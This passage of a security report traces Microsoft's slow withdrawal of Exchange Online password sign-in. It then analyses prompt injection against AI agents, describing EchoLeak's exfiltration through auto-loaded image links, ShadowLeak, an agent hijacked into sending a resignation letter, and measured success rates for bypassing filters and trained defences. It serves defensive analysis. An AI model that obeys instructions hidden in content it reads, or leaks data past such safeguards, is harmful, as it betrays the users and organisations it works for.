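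Microsoft has since paused another change to Excel's defaults. A workbook can take figures from other workbooks through links, so a budget may depend on files that nobody has opened for years. In July 2025, Microsoft told administrators in *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* (2025) that Excel would stop following links to file types that its security settings already block. On 25 November it put the change on hold without giving a new date.

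## Password sign-in for Exchange Online, a feature the vendor hosts

To block macros, Microsoft had to change the copies of Office on its customers' computers. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, runs on Microsoft's own computers, so Microsoft can refuse an unsafe kind of sign-in for every customer at once. It still took until early 2023 to remove password-only sign-in from most of the service, more than two years later than it first planned. Under a plan from January 2026, Microsoft will keep accepting password-only sign-in until at least the end of that year from scanners, printers and programs that send mail through Exchange Online.

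### Why a password alone was unsafe

With basic authentication, a program sends the username and password with every request. A phone that checks for mail every ten minutes sends the password 144 times a day, and often stores it too. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* explains that both practices make passwords easier to capture, especially if the connection is not encrypted.

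Password sign-in sends only a name and a password, so the server cannot ask for a code from the user's phone. An attacker who guesses the password, or buys one stolen from another website, can open the mailbox from anywhere. In Help Net Security's *The Exchange Online security controls organizations keep getting wrong* (2026), the Exchange specialist Scott Schnoll describes customers who required a second sign-in factor but left the old mail protocols on, which made the second factor almost useless. Those protocols also leave little record of what an intruder read.

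Microsoft's replacement, Modern Authentication, uses the OAuth 2.0 standard. The user signs in on a Microsoft page, which can require a second factor. Microsoft then gives the program a token, a string of characters to send in place of the password. The token expires and works only for one program and one service. A thief who copies it may be able to use it for a while, but can't try it on the victim's other accounts, as he could with a password.

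Outlook 2007 and 2010 cannot sign in with tokens instead of passwords, and Outlook 2013 can do so only after someone changes a setting. Companies also had to rewrite their own scripts, such as one that signs in to a shared mailbox every night to collect orders.

### How Microsoft switched off most of it

In September 2019, Microsoft gave customers until 13 October 2020 to stop using password sign-in for several ways of connecting to Exchange Online (*End of support for Basic Authentication access to Exchange Online API's*, 2019). The deadline covered POP and IMAP, which mail programs use to fetch messages; ActiveSync, which phones use; and a tool for administrators' scripts. In April 2020, Microsoft postponed the change to the second half of 2021 for customers still using password sign-in, because of COVID-19 (*Basic Authentication and Exchange Online*, 2020). In February 2021 it postponed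 the change again, without setting a new date. In September 2021 it set a date of 1 October 2022, which it kept (*Basic Authentication and Exchange Online*, 2021).

During the postponements, Microsoft went ahead with the customers least likely to object. It turned password sign-in off by default for new tenants (a tenant is one customer organisation's separate share of a cloud service). From early 2021 it also disabled the feature in existing tenants that showed no use of it, and by September 2022 it had done so in millions. Microsoft could see the sign-ins on its own servers, whereas a browser maker gets few usage reports from businesses.

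Even so, Microsoft's records could miss some usage. Amir Haque, who managed support tools for Exchange Online, said in an interview with Microsoft that very low usage is hard to detect when connections are rare. Microsoft therefore built a tool that let administrators turn a protocol back on without calling support.

From October 2021, Microsoft sent monthly usage summaries to tenants that still relied on password sign-in. It also planned trial outages for the second and third quarters of 2022, in which it would turn off password sign-in at selected tenants for 12 to 48 hours. Such an outage can reveal an undocumented dependence, but only if the dependent program runs during it. A 48-hour outage would catch a script that runs every night, but it would have about a 1 in 15 chance of catching one that runs monthly and about a 1 in 180 chance of catching one that runs yearly.

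Some replacements for password sign-in came late. Microsoft had offered tokens for POP and IMAP since 2020, but in May 2022 it was still rolling them out for programs that run unattended, according to its *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022). A company whose nightly script used IMAP therefore had about five months to rewrite it.

In the same post Microsoft ruled out exceptions after October. But on 1 September, a month before the deadline, it let every customer turn each protocol back on once, until the end of December. It admitted that after nearly three years of notices and service interruptions, "some customers are still unaware this change is coming". From October it chose tenants at random, warned each one seven days ahead, and switched off password sign-in.

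This concession was a retreat, like the withdrawal of the macro block that July, but Microsoft announced it in advance and gave it an end date. In early 2023 it switched off password sign-in for the customers who had used the extra time. After that, even its support staff could not turn password sign-in back on for those protocols. Customers could not keep running an old version, as companies did with Java, because Microsoft hosted the software that accepted the passwords. The change also reached small firms with no administrator, which had been the least likely to turn on an optional protection.

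Customers used the self-service tool "hundreds of thousands of times", Haque said, and it worked about 99.9% of the time. One customer could have run the tool for several protocols, so far fewer organisations than that may have needed more time. In May 2022 Microsoft described password sign-in as one of the most common ways that attackers got into customers' accounts, possibly the most common. Removing it very probably prevented many break-ins, but these posts don't include a before-and-after comparison or any other figure for the security benefit.

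### The exemption for sending mail

Programs send mail with a protocol called SMTP, and SMTP AUTH requires the sender to sign in first. When a clerk scans a delivery note and chooses "send to email", the scanner signs in to Microsoft's server with the name and password that someone typed into its settings years ago, then sends the message. Heating and air-conditioning systems send alerts the same way, as do customer databases and the large programs that run a company's purchasing and accounts.

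Microsoft left SMTP AUTH out of the 2019 plan because so many devices used it. It turned the feature off for millions of tenants that were not using it and left it on for the rest. It also told customers, "We can't tell though if the usage we see is valid or not". The sign-ins might come from a device such as a scanner, or from an attacker who had guessed a password. Under a rule that exempts any tenant with recent use, a company would have kept SMTP AUTH even if an attacker was the only one using it.

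| Announced | Microsoft's plan for password sign-in when sending mail |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Keep it for now |
| February 2021 | Include it in the withdrawal, with no date for tenants that use it |
| September 2021 | Leave it alone wherever a tenant uses it |
| April 2024 | Remove it in September 2025 |
| June 2025 | Reject a small share of messages from 1 March 2026 and all of them by 30 April |
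| January 2026 | Turn it off by default at the end of December 2026, let administrators turn it back on, and announce a removal date in the second half of 2027 |

In *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024), Microsoft refused all exceptions and told customers not to waste their time asking its support staff for one. When it moved the date in June 2025, it told administrators, "Expect no further delays beyond this date." It withdrew the new date 33 days before the first rejections were due.

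Some customers had believed the March deadline would hold. The University of Toronto told staff about it in July 2025 and sent a last reminder on 17 December (*Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP Client Submission in Exchange Online*, 2025). Microsoft had told the university that it had detected password sign-ins there between 20 and 24 October, and the university planned to write to the owners of the mailboxes involved. Microsoft dropped the March deadline six weeks after the reminder.

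Okta, which sells sign-in security, was also preparing. Its feature for sending notices through a customer's own mail service accepted only passwords. According to Okta's *microsoft smtp authentication end of support march 1st 2026*, the company planned to add OAuth in February 2026, a month before the cut-off, which suggests that a firm deadline can prompt a software supplier to act.

Microsoft explained the postponement in *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026), writing that many customers "face real challenges modernizing legacy email workflows". A consultant commenting under the post was glad for his clients but complained that this was the third time the Exchange team had changed something hours before an important meeting about its deadlines. The German technology site heise online, in *Exchange Online*, called such postponements a recurring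 pattern. Neowin's *Microsoft delays Exchange Online feature deprecation after feedback from IT admins* predicts there may be more.

The January plan should still help, because companies that no longer need password sign-in, or never knew they had it, will lose it without doing anything. But administrators can restore it, and Microsoft did not say how long they will be able to. Microsoft also describes the feature as "unavailable by default" for new tenants, but it is unclear whether their administrators can still turn it on. Neowin interprets the phrase to mean they cannot.

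Microsoft also included the plan in its notice to administrators, where it promised to follow up with details. The notice was last updated in January and expired on 30 March 2026.

### Equipment that Microsoft cannot update

Scripts are now fairly easy to convert because Microsoft supplies commands that sign in with tokens, and published examples are easy to find. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) explains that devices are harder. To use OAuth, a scanner has to obtain, store and renew a token. If its software can't do that, only the manufacturer can add the function, and customers who asked about it often got no useful answer. Practical 365's *HVE to Focus on Internal Recipients* also reported hearing of no rush among manufacturers to meet the 2025 deadline. A manufacturer earns little by updating a scanner it sold years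 ago, and may prefer to sell a new one.

With the earlier protocols, a user with an outdated mail program could read mail in a web browser until someone fixed the program. A scanner has no such fallback, so if Microsoft rejects its password, the scanned document doesn't arrive. The office manager may not connect the failure with a notice an administrator received months earlier.

Schnoll says that for some customers, breaking the flow of mail is worse than leaving an old protocol on. He says Microsoft often extends deadlines because its data show old sign-ins still in use and because customers ask for more time. Those records let Microsoft safely switch off millions of unused accounts, but they also gave it reasons to wait, because they showed how many customers the last step would hurt.

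Microsoft offered other ways to send mail from devices that support only password sign-in. High Volume Email is a separate service for sending messages inside an organisation. In May 2025 Microsoft promised that this service would accept passwords until September 2028, since some line-of-business applications and devices might not support anything else. Azure Communication Services, which developers use to add calls, texts and email to their programs, can also send mail to people outside the organisation. Customers can instead use another company's mail service, or their own Exchange server, which the withdrawal does not affect.

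Foley (2025), in *Exchange Online to Cut Off Some Devices and Apps Starting This Fall*, notes that both Microsoft services cost extra. Her colleague Rob Helm, an analyst, praised the long campaign against basic authentication but regretted "slowing down just short of the goal to sell tickets". Practical 365 also asks why Microsoft would allow in a new service what it calls too dangerous in the old one. Part of the answer is that High Volume Email uses special accounts and delivers only within the organisation, so a thief with a scanner's password could deceive staff but not email customers. Revenue may also have influenced Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why, in January 2026, Microsoft let customers stay on the existing route, which removed the most urgent reason to buy either service.

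Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Retires Most ACS Services in September 2028*, reports that Azure Communication Services, one of the alternatives, stopped taking new customers on 23 October 2026 and that most of it, including email, will end on 30 September 2028. A company that moved its scanners there on Microsoft's advice will have to move them again by then, and High Volume Email will stop accepting passwords the same month.

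A company can also keep its existing scanner and run a small program on its network that accepts the scanner's password and signs in to Microsoft with a token, so the password never leaves the network. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros cited good reports of this method but had not tested it. A dental practice with one scanner and no IT staff would probably need to pay someone to set it up.

Administrators can also reduce the danger without replacing anything. Microsoft advises them to turn SMTP AUTH off for the whole organisation and back on only for the accounts that need it. In a company with 500 mailboxes and one scanner, attackers can then try only one account through SMTP AUTH instead of 500. This works much like a site list and helps most if the scanner's account has a long, unique password.

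Microsoft has since gone further with another old feature, Exchange Web Services (EWS), which lets other programs read mailboxes and calendars. Microsoft began to block it by default on 1 October 2026 and plans to remove it on 1 April 2027. Techzine's *Microsoft warns about the end of Exchange Web Services* reports that administrators can keep it for a list of named programs until then, and that Microsoft would fill in the list from each tenant's use if the administrator had not. Microsoft could do something similar for accounts that send mail by password, although it would have to leave out any that only attackers were using.

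The EWS withdrawal has caused disruption. Apple's Mail and Calendar programs on the Mac still relied on EWS when Microsoft began blocking it, according to Sellers (2026), *Microsoft is now disabling Exchange Web Services (EWS) by default*. TecnoAndroid's *Exchange Online, come riattivare EWS e sbloccare le app* reports that by the end of October Microsoft was explaining how to turn EWS back on, a change that can take up to four hours to take effect. TechRadar's *Microsoft starts the countdown for the end of Exchange Web Services* reports that there will be no exceptions to the April date. Microsoft also promised no exceptions for SMTP in 2024, but it is more likely to keep its promise this time because most of what depends on EWS is software that its makers can still update.

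## Prompt injection and the state of the defences against it

Companies that use AI agents have no safer substitute to switch to, because the weakness that lets attackers hijack an agent comes from the way every current language model handles text. Microsoft, by contrast, could withdraw password sign-in because tokens did the same job more safely, and Oracle's customers could leave the Java plug-in because Web Start ran the same screens.

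### One stream of text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received so far. When a recruiter asks an agent whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, the agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV into one text and passes it to the model. Labels can mark where the CV begins, but the model processes them as more text and has no separate channel for instructions. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model may follow that instruction.

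David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a similar example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't have to use the agent, only to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a shared document or a web page. If the agent can only write summaries, the attack produces a bad summary, but if it can send mail or change records, the attacker may be able to do those things too.

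Many security staff compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to databases. Early websites inserted visitors' text directly into SQL commands, so a visitor who typed SQL into a name field could make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the text only as data to store or look up, even if it contains SQL.

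David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because a language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He writes that a language model may not suit the job if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

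In his account, SQL injection has a history similar to that of the older office features. By the time the attacks peaked, around 2010, SQL was a core part of many websites, and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins followed before better defaults made the attack rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

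Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office programs that answers questions using a company's documents. To answer an employee, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It can open only what that employee can, but a finance director can open a great deal.

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could get at this material by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it later received the number CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker worded the instructions as an ordinary business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions did not flag them. When the recipient later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with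 the company's documents.

Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program that displayed the answer automatically loaded that address, as it would a picture, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft had also built safeguards to remove outside links and restrict where pictures could come from, but the researchers got past each one.

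Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that the attack could expose any text Copilot was working from, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched. Aim Labs thought most organisations with Copilot had probably been at risk, because the default settings allowed the attack. The only reported leaks were in the researchers' demonstrations. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

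Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything, because Microsoft hosts Copilot, as it does Exchange Online. The full fix still came about four months after the private report.

### Why one repair does not cover the next attack

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded pictures from incoming outside content. That blocks one route for leaking data, but the model still reads outside mail and internal files as one text. Programmers could fix the 2026 flaw in Internet Explorer's old engine by correcting the code that failed to check link addresses, but a language model has no such line of code to correct. A filter that recognises EchoLeak's wording would miss a paraphrase, and David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

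Researchers have since found related flaws. One, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible instructions could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. OpenAI's servers sent the data, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of victims.

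Copilot had another such flaw a year after EchoLeak. The Next Web reported that the security company Varonis had combined three bugs in Copilot's search so that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar and files. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft attributes the flaw to command injection and says that it has fully mitigated the problem, with no known exploitation. This attack was harder to carry out than EchoLeak because the victim had to click a link.

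On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expects to reduce the risk over time by finding attacks before criminals do. OpenAI sells the agent, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem, though warning customers in advance also puts a vendor in a better position when something goes wrong.

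### What would count as a mature defence

A defence can usefully be called mature if it meets three conditions that an outsider can check. Perfect safety is too strict a standard, since Chrome and Windows don't meet it either. First, either people who don't work for the vendor have measured how often the defence fails against attackers who adapt to it, or its design guarantees that a class of attacks cannot work. Second, the vendor turns it on by default. Third, users accept its drawbacks, which means that most leave it on when they could turn it off. Parameterised queries meet all three conditions, but too few customers at first accepted Microsoft's macro block in 2022.

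A failure rate above zero can be acceptable if a company knows the rate. Suppose the invented company's agent saves $1 million a year and a hijack would cost the company $20 million. The agent is worth having while the chance of a hijack stays below 5% a year. If the company also counts $80 million of harm to its customers and suppliers, the limit falls to 1%.

Tests of a defence have to involve adaptive attackers, who see why an attempt failed and change the next one. A static test replays a fixed list of old attacks, so a developer can do well on it by preparing for that list.

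### Training, markings and filters

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, used programs that repeatedly proposed, scored and revised attacks, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original reports gave attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

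The simplest defences add markings or reminders to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. In a static test, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks beat both defences more than 95% of the time. Many successful attacks presented the malicious step as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task, and repeating the task does not help against that. These methods have almost no downside for the user, so developers have little reason to leave them out, but they provide weak protection on their own.

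Another approach is to train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static test, but the researchers raised it to 96%. They conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. In image recognition, training has produced real resistance only when developers searched for new attacks during training.

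OpenAI does something similar for Atlas. It trained a language model to attack the agent by trial and error, then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's attacking model can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. OpenAI's post gives no failure rate before or after the training, so customers can't tell how much the training helped.

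Users barely notice this kind of training. Its likely drawback is that a model trained to ignore instructions in documents will sometimes ignore ones the user wants it to follow, such as the steps on a supplier's returns form.

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks text going into or out of the main model. Nasr and colleagues got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth filter, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Their attack program had access to each filter's confidence scores, which many real attackers would not have. But human participants also got past the filters hundreds of times, and combining several safeguards did not stop the attacks.

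Filters have a more visible drawback because they also stop harmless text. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real ones. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of messages and a company's agents read 20,000 a day, someone has to check 200 of them. The researchers still recommend filters as a limited defence against unsophisticated attackers. In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7% said their organisations had bought and deployed dedicated tools of this kind. The rest either had not or could not say.

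### Attack rates in 2026

Models have become harder to hijack since those tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which the security firm Gray Swan tested 13 leading models. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. They hijacked every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

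Even these low rates matter because an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the hundred succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate of repeated attacks has to be measured in tests.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat took others from the system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a later model. The newest figures are from November 2026, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, for which Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested four Google models and three that anyone can download.

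| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | How often the attacker succeeded | Whose test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | Gray Swan | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% | Anthropic | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | Anthropic | VentureBeat |
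| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | Anthropic | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, general benchmark | 15 | 2.0% | Gray Swan | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon, calling tools, no extra safeguards | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% | Google DeepMind | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, calling tools | 150 / 320 | 95–99% / 99% | Google DeepMind | Kurakin and colleagues |

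The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the models, but they show how much the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate would rise to 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, still far above 4.7% but lower than the calculated ones, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others.

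A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through the screen. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clerks use to fill in web forms.

The strongest evidence of progress comes from browser tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but the test is Anthropic's own, and 129 scenarios are too few to show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 2%, attackers would fail in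 all 129 about 7% of the time. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Vendors also choose what to publish. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for four settings and for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for connectors (the links between an agent and other systems), based on known attacks. Google published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models, but by October it had reported how well Gemini 4 Argon resists injection. Kurakin and colleagues cite that report for the finding that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

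Their own study shows why such a figure can mislead, since a defence can look perfect when it is tested only against weak attackers. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, while an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. Weaker Gemini models acting as the attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in every scenario within 150 attempts. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end.

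The comparison also shows that models are getting better at resisting attacks. Against the same strong attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 3 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 and Argon in 87. But better models are also better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues found that the models best at another kind of hacking were largely the best at prompt injection. A failure rate measured this year may therefore be too low next year, even if nobody changes the agent.

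The study probably makes the products look weaker than they are, because Google turned off the safeguards outside its models and the attacker's goals were mostly harmless. A model that would refuse to leak a password might not refuse these. The researchers chose such goals because an attacker can sometimes combine harmless steps into a harmful act. In a smaller test with all the safeguards on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 still hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

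Trained resistance is on by default in these models, and users hardly notice its drawbacks. It is not yet mature because failure rates are still high in some settings and vendors themselves ran most of the adaptive tests on the newest models. Gray Swan's benchmark is an exception, but a company can't use its 2.0% failure rate after 15 attempts to predict the rate after several hundred. Nor can the company use it to work out the chance of a hijack in a year, which depends on how many attackers try.

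### Asking the user first

Agents can also ask a person for confirmation before taking important actions. Atlas does this before certain steps, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Such a request could have stopped the resignation letter if the user had read it before answering.

Users tend to stop reading approval requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, warns that people may ignore them or click through, leaving only an illusion of oversight. Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve 40 steps a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The clerk will approve harmless requests for about 250 days for each malicious one. Office users learned to click "Enable Content" in much the same way.

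Asking the clerk to confirm more actions makes the agent safer only if the clerk keeps paying attention, and each request takes up time the agent was supposed to save. The Forum adds that people cannot practically review every output when several agents work in parallel. Confirmation also works only when there is a visible action to approve. EchoLeak sent data out when Copilot's answer appeared on the screen, so there was no step at which Copilot would have asked for approval.

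Atlas asks users to confirm some actions by default, which is an obvious inconvenience. But neither OpenAI nor the Forum reports how often users notice a malicious request, so nobody yet knows how often this defence fails.

### Designs that limit what outside text can do

The remaining defences assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and use ordinary software to limit the damage. One rule is never to give an agent, at once, all three abilities that security practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that follows this rule cannot send private data to an outsider on that outsider's instructions. Copilot had all three abilities. It could not send email by itself, but data could leave through automatically loaded images, a route its designers had tried to block.

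Removing any of the three takes away something useful. Companies can set Copilot to ignore outside email, but then it can't summarise suppliers' messages for an accounts clerk. OpenAI recommends running the Atlas agent without the user's logins when a task doesn't need them, but without logins the agent can't do most work in a mailbox or a customer database.

David C likes a related rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an insurer's agent that has just read a stranger's email could not open the claims records, because the insurer would not let the stranger open them. But the agent may need those records to answer the email.

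CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to leave the agent more useful. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to read the total on a supplier's invoice and enter it in the ledger. CaMeL turns her request into a short program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before each action. Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a payment, because the steps come from the clerk's request. The text can still supply a false total, as any dishonest invoice can.

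Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, works in a similar way. The software labels each piece of data by where it came from and who may see it, then blocks any action that would break the rules for those labels. A rule against sending confidential data to outside addresses could have stopped EchoLeak in Copilot, if it also covered loading images. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes designs for different kinds of work, and David C recommends it alongside CaMeL.

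These designs come closest to the guarantee in the definition, because their protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. None of them was among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But the guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and the interpreter can have bugs like any other software.

These defences are less mature when it comes to being on by default and keeping agents useful. The Frontier Model Forum presents CaMeL as a design developers have worked out, not as a setting customers already have. The Forum also cautions that fixed controls alone may not give users the balance of security and usefulness they want. Such controls suit a task whose steps are known in advance, such as copying a total into a ledger. They work much less well for a request like "deal with whatever this customer is asking for", because the customer's text has to influence what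 the agent does.

Someone also has to write the rules. To use such a design for claims, an insurer would need someone who knows which records each kind of request may access and where the results may be sent. Many companies have lost that knowledge about their older applications.

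## How far business work already depends on AI agents

The weakness that lets attackers hijack AI agents would matter less if companies could stop using agents whenever an attack appeared. Many large companies now use them, but the evidence to late 2026 suggests that few have reorganised their work so much that stopping would be hard. Use is growing fastest among the largest customers, which vendors have the most reason to listen to.

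A company can use an AI agent without depending on it. If an agent that summarises a clerk's overnight email stops working, the clerk can read the email herself. The company depends on the agent once nobody has the job of reading that email, or once the agent passes the orders in it straight to the warehouse. Most surveys measure use, so they give only indirect evidence of dependence.

### What the adoption figures count

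*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. It defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%.

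McKinsey's 40% figure excludes respondents whose firms are only experimenting with or piloting agents, but includes those whose firms are scaling them in just one department. Across all respondents, no more than 12% reported scaling agents in any single function. These are percentages of respondents, not companies, so a firm with five respondents counts five times.

McKinsey also asked whether AI of any kind had added to earnings before interest and taxes, and 37% of respondents said it had, about the same share as in 2025. The result is more believable because McKinsey sells advice on AI and had no obvious reason to make the returns look small.

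The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of business AI use, sending questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It has changed its question on AI twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. It then asked about use in any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, though much of that increase probably came from the new wording.

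The later growth is easier to trust, because the question stayed the same until October 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tracks the series, reports that 17.3% of US businesses with employees used AI in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

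The Census question does not separate agents from other AI, so a shop that used voice recognition once in two weeks would count as an AI user. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports higher use in some sectors from the earlier cases, with 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses using AI in early May, compared with about 14% in retail.

Surveys of small firms give much higher numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses. Because these owners had sought out business training, they probably try new tools sooner than most.

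| Source | Who answered | What counted | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% (May–June 2026) | 27% (2025) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% (May–June 2026) | About the same (2025) |
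| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses with employees | Any AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) | 17.3% (November 2025) |
| Willison, from Census data | US businesses with at least 250 employees | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% (October 2026) | About 30% (February 2026) |
| The Tribune, from Goldman Sachs | Small business owners trained by Goldman Sachs | Any AI | 86% (August 2026) | 77% (2025) |
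| The Tribune, from Goldman Sachs | The same owners | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% (August 2026) | |

The last two rows come closest to separating use from dependence. In the same survey, only 18% of owners used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), and most relied on separate chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of those who used AI, 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, so most would lose little money by dropping them.

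### Four layers of dependence

Dependence on an agent can build up in four layers: staff get used to it, the company builds connectors and instructions for one product, the agent gets standing permissions, and the company reorganises jobs around it. Most of the named examples are Microsoft's claims to investors about its best customers.

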